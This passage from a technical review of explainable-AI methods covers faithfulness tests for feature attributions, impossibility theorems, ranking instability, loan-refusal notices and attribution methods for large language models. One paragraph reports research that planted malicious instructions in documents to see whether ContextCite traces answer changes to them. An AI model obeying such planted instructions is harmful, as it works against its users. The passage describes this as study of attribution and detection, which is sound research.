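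So the choice of perturbation decides which attribution is rated more faithful, even though the model, the applicant and the formula for infidelity stay the same. It can also favour one method from the start. Subhash and colleagues observe that LIME's explanations are optimal when measured by infidelity, which makes sense if the test alters inputs much as LIME does. Han and colleagues' experiments showed the same advantage for methods whose own neighbourhood resembled the test's.

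### Inputs the model has never seen

All these tests run f on inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data. If an analyst paints half a photograph grey and the probability of "dog" falls, it may be because evidence of a dog was removed or because the network never trained on such images. The problem is worse here than in tests of surrogates, because a test of an attribution uses the fall in output as its evidence, while a surrogate g can still agree with f on an unfamiliar input.

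In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how deletion scores depend on the baseline, the content that replaces deleted pixels. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, using baselines of noise, single colours, local averages and versions of the image that kept only some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one baseline to another.

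Even for a linear model, the best attribution method provably depends on the faithfulness test, so the complexity of deep networks is not the cause. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. For example, take the model f = 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 10). Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for x1 and by 10 for x2, so x2 is more important in the deletion test. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so x1 is more important in the noise test.

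Insertion gave much steadier rankings than deletion, but the steadiness came from a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an all-baseline image, and 80 per cent of the score built up while the image was still very unlike the network's training images. With deletion, 80 per cent built up while the images were still fairly normal. A method can therefore score well on insertion by quickly restoring a recognisable picture, even if it doesn't identify what the network relied on in the original.

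Picard and colleagues then looked for a baseline that removes information without producing strange images, but no existing baseline did both well. With most of them, the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the baseline replaced the whole image. They propose generating an image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer and using pieces of it to replace the removed parts of the input. This improves the trade-off, but each model needs its own baseline.

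Another solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking words as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Such training removes the doubt about what a drop in the model's output means, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing black box.

### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic fix called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The analyst uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and records how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network has been trained on altered images, a large fall should mean that the method ranked informative pixels highly. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods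 did no better than a random ranking.

The drawback is that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original model, f. Suppose f uses only x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. The attribution (1, 0) is then correct for f. If the analyst removes x1 and retrains, the new model can use x2 without losing accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score. ROAR measures whether the highlighted features hold information that the rest of the input lacks, which can be useful to know about a dataset but does not show what f does.

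Retraining also lets information leak. If a method always highlights the outline of the object, the removed pixels leave a hole in that shape, and the new network can learn to recognise it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a successor, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), which fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours to make the hole harder to detect. The survey also reports that ROAR can rank the same methods inconsistently depending on whether the analyst removes the most or least important pixels first.

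### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) changed the model rather than the input. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the last layer back to the first. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing true about the classes. In each test, they compared the new heat maps with the originals using rank correlation and two measures of image similarity.

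Some maps barely depended on the network's training. According to Subhash and colleagues, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's later layers, changed a great deal when the network was trained on random labels, as they should. Guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT still produced maps that could mislead a user. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some methods act partly as edge detectors, and that multiplying a gradient by the input lets the input dominate the result. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to black pixels whatever the network's weights are, so any two of its maps of the same photograph match in the black areas.

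The randomisation test can expose an unfaithful method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful. A program that printed a scrambled copy of the network's weights as its "attribution" would pass, because its output would change completely with every new set of weights. A high similarity score is also ambiguous for methods that multiply by the input, since the similarity may come from the input image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses a recent version of the test that averages the rank correlation between the attributions before and after randomisation, but applies it to only 100 of its 1,000 images because of the computation required.

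### Planted answers and planted faults

When a real model has no known correct attribution, researchers can generate data in which they know which parts determine the label, train a model on it and compare the model's attributions with those parts. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes this comparison with several scores, including one for how closely the estimated importance overlaps with the known importance and one for how well a method separates relevant regions from irrelevant ones.

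This avoids altered inputs, but the planted answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If two parts of an image both reveal the label, a model can use either, and a faithful attribution will then differ from the planted one. Writing the model by hand removes that doubt, but more than one attribution can still be defensible, as (3, 2) and (2, 1) are for the loan score, even though its formula is known.

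Even when explanations are compared with a fixed answer, the result depends on how the match is scored. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) ranked candidate ground truths for medical and synthetic images by how well explanations matched them, first using "soft" scores and then "hard" ones, which apply a threshold. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.67 on two-dimensional synthetic images. On the MosMed medical data it was negative, and the top-ranked ground truth changed for 75 per cent of the explanation methods.

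In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn attributions into a predictor and compare it with the model f on new cases. For each feature, they plot the SHAP or LIME values of many cases against the feature's value and average them in 20 bins to get a curve. The predictor is the sum of these curves plus a constant. Over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP reached an average R² of 0.798 and LIME 0.540. To check the measure, they introduced a deliberate fault by shuffling the values within each curve. The scores fell to −0.416 and −0.218, which is worse than always predicting the average.

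They then tested established metrics on damaged explanations. Infidelity did not handle a shuffled explanation correctly. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated an attribution is, gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. These two are not meant to measure faithfulness, but many evaluations report them beside metrics that are.

Selbæk and Hammer's score evaluates a method over a whole dataset and does not capture interactions between features. For the loan score, the averaged Shapley values, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, have an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.94 for the best linear surrogate. Each applicant's Shapley values are exact for the chosen baseline, so the lower R² comes from the averaging and not from an error in any single explanation.

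### Do the tests agree with each other?

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features on which sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity each favour a different explanation. The model's score is 20 with all features present, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated using each explanation's two top-ranked features, and infidelity is calculated by removing one feature at a time.

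| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly matches the fall caused by removing each feature separately, but its top two features produce only 1 of the 20 points on their own. Removing features 3 and 4 together causes a fall of 19 points, although removing them separately causes falls of only 2 and 1. Extra sampling would not resolve this conflict, because every entry in the table is exact.

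Faithfulness metrics only partly agree when applied to real models. *DocXEval* (2026) used different metrics to rank explanation methods for models that read documents, then measured how well the rankings correlated. Five metrics agreed strongly, including faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and AOPC (a metric similar to deletion that averages the fall in output). Sensitivity-n had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other metrics. Monotonicity and one other metric had no correlation with the rest. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears, because they all remove features and record the change in output, and so could share the same errors.

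Two versions of the same faithfulness metric can give different results. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared a conventional faithfulness score with a version based only on ranks, using explanations of 100 cases from each of three credit datasets. The correlations between the two scores were 0.72, 0.79 and 0.80. These are high, but the two versions could still order similar explanations differently.

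In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for heat maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that judged some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". A paper that reports a single faithfulness score therefore shows that its method does well on that test, but the method may not perform best on others.

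### Degrees of faithfulness

Part of the disagreement over how to measure faithfulness comes from what the word means. In natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because a strict standard would reject nearly every explanation. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its purpose.

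In line with this view, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of changes to the input and a stated *tolerance*, the largest acceptable error in predicting their effects. Stating both lets others check the claim. For single removals, (3, 2) is faithful to the loan score with a tolerance of zero. If the family also includes removing both features, (3, 2) needs a tolerance of 2 points, (2, 1) needs 1, and (2.33, 1.33) needs 0.67, the lowest possible.

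Jacovi and Goldberg also separated faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A test that compares the words an explanation highlights with the words human readers marked as important measures plausibility. For the newsgroup classifier, a faithful explanation has to highlight "Posting". An explanation that highlighted "God" instead would seem more plausible but would hide the fault. Heat maps from an edge detector can mislead people in the same way, because the outline of a dog looks like a sensible reason to answer "dog".

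A year later, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it by considering the causal story that people read into an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues agree that it is incomplete. In their view, most metrics are meant to check a claim against the model's behaviour, but they differ in which claim they check, which changes to the input they treat as relevant and how they combine the results. Those choices have to depend on what the explanation is used for.

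### Choosing a test for a loan refusal

American law requires a lender that refuses credit to state the "principal reasons", and official guidance says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and lists the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference in model output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ranking the possible notices by a form of faithfulness correlation that uses the same weights as Kernel SHAP.

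They argue that the law's purpose helps determine the baseline. The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. The bank's method allows this, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every factor.

The purpose of an attribution does not settle how it should treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that gives the two largest reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting an error in either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. An applicant whose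 credit use was misreported would have no reason from the notice to check it.

Ranking the factors by how much the output changes when each is removed alone would put both on the notice. But this rule fails if the model adds 4 when at least one of the factors is present. Removing just one would then change nothing, and the notice would leave out both.

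## What can be inferred about a model from an explanation?

Consider two models with a single feature, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², where the case to explain is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 and lowers the output of g to 0.88.

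The attribution is correct for both functions. It is the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0, so concluding that a higher x would raise the output requires a further assumption about the shape of the function. Similarly, an attribution of zero doesn't show that the function ignores x. Both x − x² and a function that ignores x have an attribution of 0 here, but the output of x − x² falls as x rises past 1.

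### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat the reader's inference as a statistical test. The reader sees only the attributions for one case and must use them to choose between two claims about what the model does when one feature changes slightly, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. A test is any rule for making this choice, including a randomized one.

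The *specificity* of a rule is its probability of giving the right answer when the score rises, and its *sensitivity* is the same probability when the score falls. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the claim. Someone who ignores the attributions and always answers "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a coin toss gives 0.5 for each. Either way, the two add up to 1. The theorem shows that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

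specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The proof works like the example with one feature. Someone can keep a function the same near x = 1 and change it elsewhere so that its output at 0 has any chosen value. By completeness, the attribution can then have any value too, so a function that rises near x = 1 and one that falls there can have the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues use a form of linearity that applies when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature to get the attribution that its own function would get alone.

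The theorem requires that the feature can vary over a range around the case, and that some of the baseline's weight lies outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model, dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope everywhere.

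SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) are mistaken when they describe this theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The theorem is stronger than Han and colleagues' result that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, because it concerns the neighbourhood of the case being explained.

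The plain gradient, which is not complete, can be used to answer one of these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough neighbourhood, it can always distinguish an output that barely changes from one that changes noticeably. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee, however small the neighbourhood, because they also depend on f's behaviour near the baseline.

### How often the inference fails

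Drawing simple models at random is one way to find out how often readers would go wrong in practice, which a worst-case theorem does not show. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the baseline inputs have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of similar models, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

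They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases per network. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each case, changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction.

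SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The version of LIME tested added Gaussian noise to the features, as C-LIME does, so its results may not apply to the public LIME software, which uses binary features.

Part of the failure comes from the researchers' rule for predicting the direction of change, which compares each attribution with a fixed threshold. They say this is consistent with how others use these methods, but it can fail even for a linear model. If f = 3x and the baseline is 0, a case at x = −1 has an attribution of −3, although the output rises with x. This error cannot occur if the baseline is the feature's minimum, because no case lies below it. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally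 did better with a minimum baseline than with an average one. The theorem does not have this weakness, since it covers every possible rule.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output near a case, an analyst can try n random values of the feature within a range δ and look for a change. Suppose f is known never to change faster than L per unit. The test then gives no false alarms, and it detects a feature that can change the output by ε or more with a probability of at least

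1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90 per cent.

People rarely know L for a real black box. Without it, finding a change in the output is still conclusive, but failing to find one is not. Lack of access is a larger obstacle, because a bank can run its own model thousands of times but a rejected applicant usually cannot run it at all.

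### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

A reader who cannot run the model may still know something about it, for instance that it is a shallow decision tree. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (November 2026 version) uses such knowledge to define when an explanation is *informative*. The definition starts with all the functions that the model could be, given what the reader knows. The prediction for a case rules out every function that gives a different output for that case, and the explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it narrows the outputs that the model could give on a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

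In the one-feature example, a reader who knows that f(1) = 1 and that the attribution is 1 can work out that f(0) = 0. If f must be a straight line, it can only be f(x) = x. If f can be any continuous function, its output at 0.5 could still be anything.

The paper applies this definition to gradients, SHAP with the interventional value function, counterfactuals and *anchors*. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 0.8 and no missed payments", together with its precision. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained.

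| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the gradient is bounded and cannot change faster than a known rate, or the polynomial has a bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
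| Anchor with 100% precision | – | the model is a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the output cannot change faster than a known rate and the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is any tree or continuous function |

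An anchor with perfect precision and a nearest counterfactual each establish the model's decision for a whole region of inputs. If the nearest input with a different decision is 2 units away, every input closer than that gets the same decision as the input being explained. In practice, software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

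The negative results all have a similar cause. A flexible function can produce the required explanation using a tiny part of the input space and take any values elsewhere. SHAP values, for instance, depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep tree can fit any finite sample of other inputs with leaves small enough to exclude every input that shares a feature value with the explained input.

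SHAP is uninformative even for a sum of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. Such a sum is a generalised additive model, and SHAP recovers the curves of such models, but each SHAP value gives only the height of one curve at one point, relative to the curve's average. Explaining more cases gives more points but does not constrain the curve between them. The paper proves that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for these sums of trees.

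This standard is demanding because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Someone who sees a smooth pattern in a thousand SHAP values may reasonably expect it to continue, but that expectation doesn't count. The standard is easy to meet in another way, because SHAP values can count as informative even if they exclude very little. This is true even for a tree with a maximum depth of 20, which can have more than a million leaves. The paper therefore treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. It recommends supplying some fact about the model along with the explanation, such as how quickly the output can change.

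### Rankings that change with retraining

Many readers rank features by the average size of their SHAP values to see which matter most overall. If features are correlated, this ranking can depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data with different random seeds. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, each ranked above the other in about half of the models.

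When retraining can reverse the order of two features' attributions, no ranking of features can match each model's own attributions, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. Suppose one training run produces a model that gives income a larger attribution than savings, and another run produces the reverse. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of them higher, say income. If the ranking stays the same after retraining, it also puts income higher for the model that gives savings the larger attribution, so it does not match that model.

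The four-line proof depends entirely on the premise that both orders occur. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when two correlated features play interchangeable roles and training involves some randomness. Correlation alone is not enough. In 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

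The researchers trained 20 boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10 per cent of the models. By this measure, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

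A single unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, so these figures do not mean that 68 per cent of rankings are wrong. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 per cent a conservative estimate, since 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But a pair can also be wrongly counted as unstable. One that reverses in only 5 per cent of training runs has about a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold with 20 models, and a dataset with many correlated pairs is more likely to contain at least one that does.

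Their remedy, called DASH, is to train several models and average the SHAP importance of each feature across them. Features that are too close to separate count as tied, so the ranking no longer orders every pair. In tests on synthetic data, the rate at which correlated features changed places fell from between 16 and 19 per cent for single models to between 3 and 4 per cent for averages over 25 models. To bring the rate for a given pair down to 5 per cent, the number of models must be at least

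M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the two features' average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across training runs. If the gap is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120.

Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which features are useful for predicting a disease, because there is no reason to favour any single training run. It is less suitable for explaining one particular model's decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications and found that for 43 per cent of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal varied across 25 models. They recommend DASH for refusal notices. However, American lenders must state the factors they actually considered, and an average that includes 24 other models could name a factor that had little effect on the decision. A fixed model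 gives the same ranking every time, so instability matters only when someone retrains the model or generalises from it.

### Debugging, exploration and legal use

A developer can use an explanation as a hint about where to look for a fault and then confirm the fault with a separate test, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the newsgroup classifier. The impossibility theorems do not undermine this use, because the conclusion depends on the follow-up test and a misleading hint only wastes some time. Given the theorems, however, a developer cannot safely conclude that a model has no fault just because its explanations look sensible.

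In exploratory work, researchers often discard features whose SHAP values are small on average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature that the model depends on. They construct a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because SHAP also uses the function's outputs outside the ring, which can cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

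The solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the cases include combinations from outside the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average SHAP value on such data is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's predictions. The result also holds for Kernel SHAP, even if its estimates of the Shapley values are poor. It does not contradict the finding that any finite number of SHAP explanations can be uninformative, because it concerns a feature's average effect, not the output for a particular input. It applies only to the model being explained, since a retrained model might rely on a feature that had little effect on the original model's predictions.

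Explanations are hardest to rely on in legal disputes, where the reader usually cannot test the model and whoever supplies it can make its explanations misleading. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that, even when the supplier is honest, common explanations do not give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. Suppose a LIME explanation implausibly suggests that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. The model probably contains an error, but the error may affect only other applicants with similar details. Counterfactuals and anchors can likewise reveal a wrong decision for a similar applicant without showing that this applicant's decision was wrong.

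Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for a challenge. The bank may have used incorrect data about the applicant or ignored a fact that would have changed the decision. Equally well-supported models may also disagree about the applicant. The paper argues that European data-protection law already gives people some rights to this kind of evidence. A bank that trains 25 models to average their SHAP values could easily check for disagreement by counting how many would have approved the loan.

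*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that information about the model's uncertainty can help someone challenge a decision, even though it is not really an explanation. If an official makes the final decision, the person affected also needs to know how the official used the model's recommendation.

An attribution can still help an applicant decide which of the bank's records to check first. If a record is wrong, the applicant can ask the bank to correct it and run the model again. A different result would be grounds for reversing the decision, whether or not the attribution described the model accurately.

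## How do the two approaches work on large language models?

A loan model turns a fixed list of features into one score, while a large language model takes a text prompt and generates more text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. So to explain an answer with a surrogate or an attribution, an analyst must first divide the prompt into features and turn the answer into a number.

The number to be explained is usually the probability that the model would write the same answer again. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. The features can be words, sentences or whole documents, and a 0 in the simplified input means that the analyst has deleted that feature or replaced it with a placeholder.

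Many large language models run only on their owners' servers. Outsiders send prompts through an interface that returns text and, at best, the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. They cannot access gradients or other internal quantities. The log-probabilities are enough to score a one-word answer such as "True", but a longer answer may contain tokens that the interface does not list.

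### Attributing a statement to sentences

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, finds the parts of a prompt that led a model to make a statement. These may not be the parts that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date, nothing in the prompt supports the date, but removing the misread sentence should make the error less likely. The method has five steps:

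1. It divides the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. It makes at least 32 altered copies, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
3. It runs the model on each copy to get p, the probability of the original statement.
4. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does. For very small p, this is almost the same as the log-probability.
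5. It uses Lasso to fit a sparse linear model that predicts these values from the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the attributions.

This is LIME's regression without the kernel. A typical copy lacks half the sentences, so the surrogate covers all possible cuts to the prompt, not only small ones.

A few copies are enough because most statements depend on few sentences. In theory, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, two of which mattered. An explanation therefore takes about 32 times as much computation as the answer itself, although the runs can take place in parallel and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

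Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the log-probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the attributions predicted the order of the probabilities after random deletions. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attributions based on gradients, attention weights, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. ContextCite has an advantage on the second measure because it trains on the same kind of random deletions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also reports that linear surrogates can faithfully predict the effects of deletions.

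The researchers also planted malicious instructions in documents. When an instruction changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 per cent of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 prompts each. In one apparent miss, a model refused to summarise an article that contained a planted string, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation. The model refused even when the planted string was removed.

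Repeated information is harder for a linear surrogate to represent. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and the value in step 4 is 4 if the model sees either document and 0 if it sees neither. With enough copies and no Lasso penalty, each document gets a coefficient of 2, although deleting just one does not change the value. With five such documents, each coefficient falls to 0.25, and Lasso may set them all to zero.

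Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two other problems. After writing "He was born in 1990", a model can work out "He is 34 years old" from its own answer, so the surrogate may not attribute the second statement to the prompt. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, such as by making "he" refer to someone else. They suggest testing each surrogate on a few copies it was not trained on.

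### Adding interactions

In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", a method with one number per word gives positive scores to "never" and "fails", though both words usually sound negative. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, add terms for groups of words. They write the output as

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where S is the set of features kept, T runs over every possible set of features, and |S ∩ T| is the number of features that S and T share. For the loan score, F is 1 for the empty set, −1 for x1, −0.5 for x2 and 0.5 for the pair. The first three terms give −0.5 + 2·z1 + z2, the linear surrogate fitted with equal weights. The fourth removes its remaining errors.

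A 300-word review has 2³⁰⁰ terms, so SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero and on the large ones involving few words. It chooses which words to delete with an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. If SPEX switches a set of words between kept and deleted in every copy, a term changes sign when it includes an odd number of those words. The pattern of sign changes over several switches identifies the words in a large term, so SPEX does not have to test every group.

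Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random deletions for each prompt. They used a small classifier for the reviews and a Llama model with three billion parameters for the questions.

| Task | Length of input | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Questions on several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
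| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions on one passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

The perfect score on short reviews is unsurprising because a 12-word review has only 4,096 possible simplified inputs, and the settings used for these results allow 21,504 runs of the model. On long inputs, SPEX leaves a quarter to a half of the variation unexplained. SHAP's negative scores do not mean that its Shapley values are wrong, because the test deletes about half the features, while SHAP gives the most weight to inputs that are almost complete or almost empty.

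SPEX needs between 1,008 and 43,008 runs of the model for one explanation, depending on the settings and the length of the input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of words has a large term, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them on the model's outputs for altered prompts, calculates the terms from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity.

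On average, ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a sparse linear surrogate. It still needs far more runs than ContextCite, between 768 and 3,072 for a prompt of 64 sentences at the paper's settings. The explanation is also a simplified copy of a tree surrogate, so it can be no better than the trees, which do badly when a large group term has no large subgroups. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and few people could take in 200 of them.

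These methods can suggest why a closed model fails. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a trolley heading *away* from five people. It wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because they resemble the wording of the original puzzle. For a small Llama model, SPEX instead pointed to a final sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the errors unexplained.

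### Replacing part of the network

Deleting text shows what an answer depends on, but not how the model computes it. A *replacement model* combines a surrogate with attribution to explain the computation. A more readable surrogate replaces part of the network, and attributions then trace how the surrogate's parts produce the answer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this method at Anthropic, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each layer of a language model, *attention* moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network whose units are easier to label, to reproduce the outputs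 of all the MLPs. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active units,

where y_ℓ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's version of it. Like LIME's objective, this trades fit against complexity. The largest transcoders had 10 million units for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, but an average of only 88 and 235 were active on any token. Their normalised reconstruction errors were 11.5 and 21.7 per cent.

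When the largest transcoder for the research model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was at least 80 per cent confident. Even so, an explanation of the replacement would often explain a different answer from the one the original model gave.

The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add an *error term* to every layer, equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and the scaling factors between layers at their original values. The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, but only by construction, like SHAP's local accuracy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses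 the same technique, notes that the match holds only for the given input.

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of the link from unit s to unit t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

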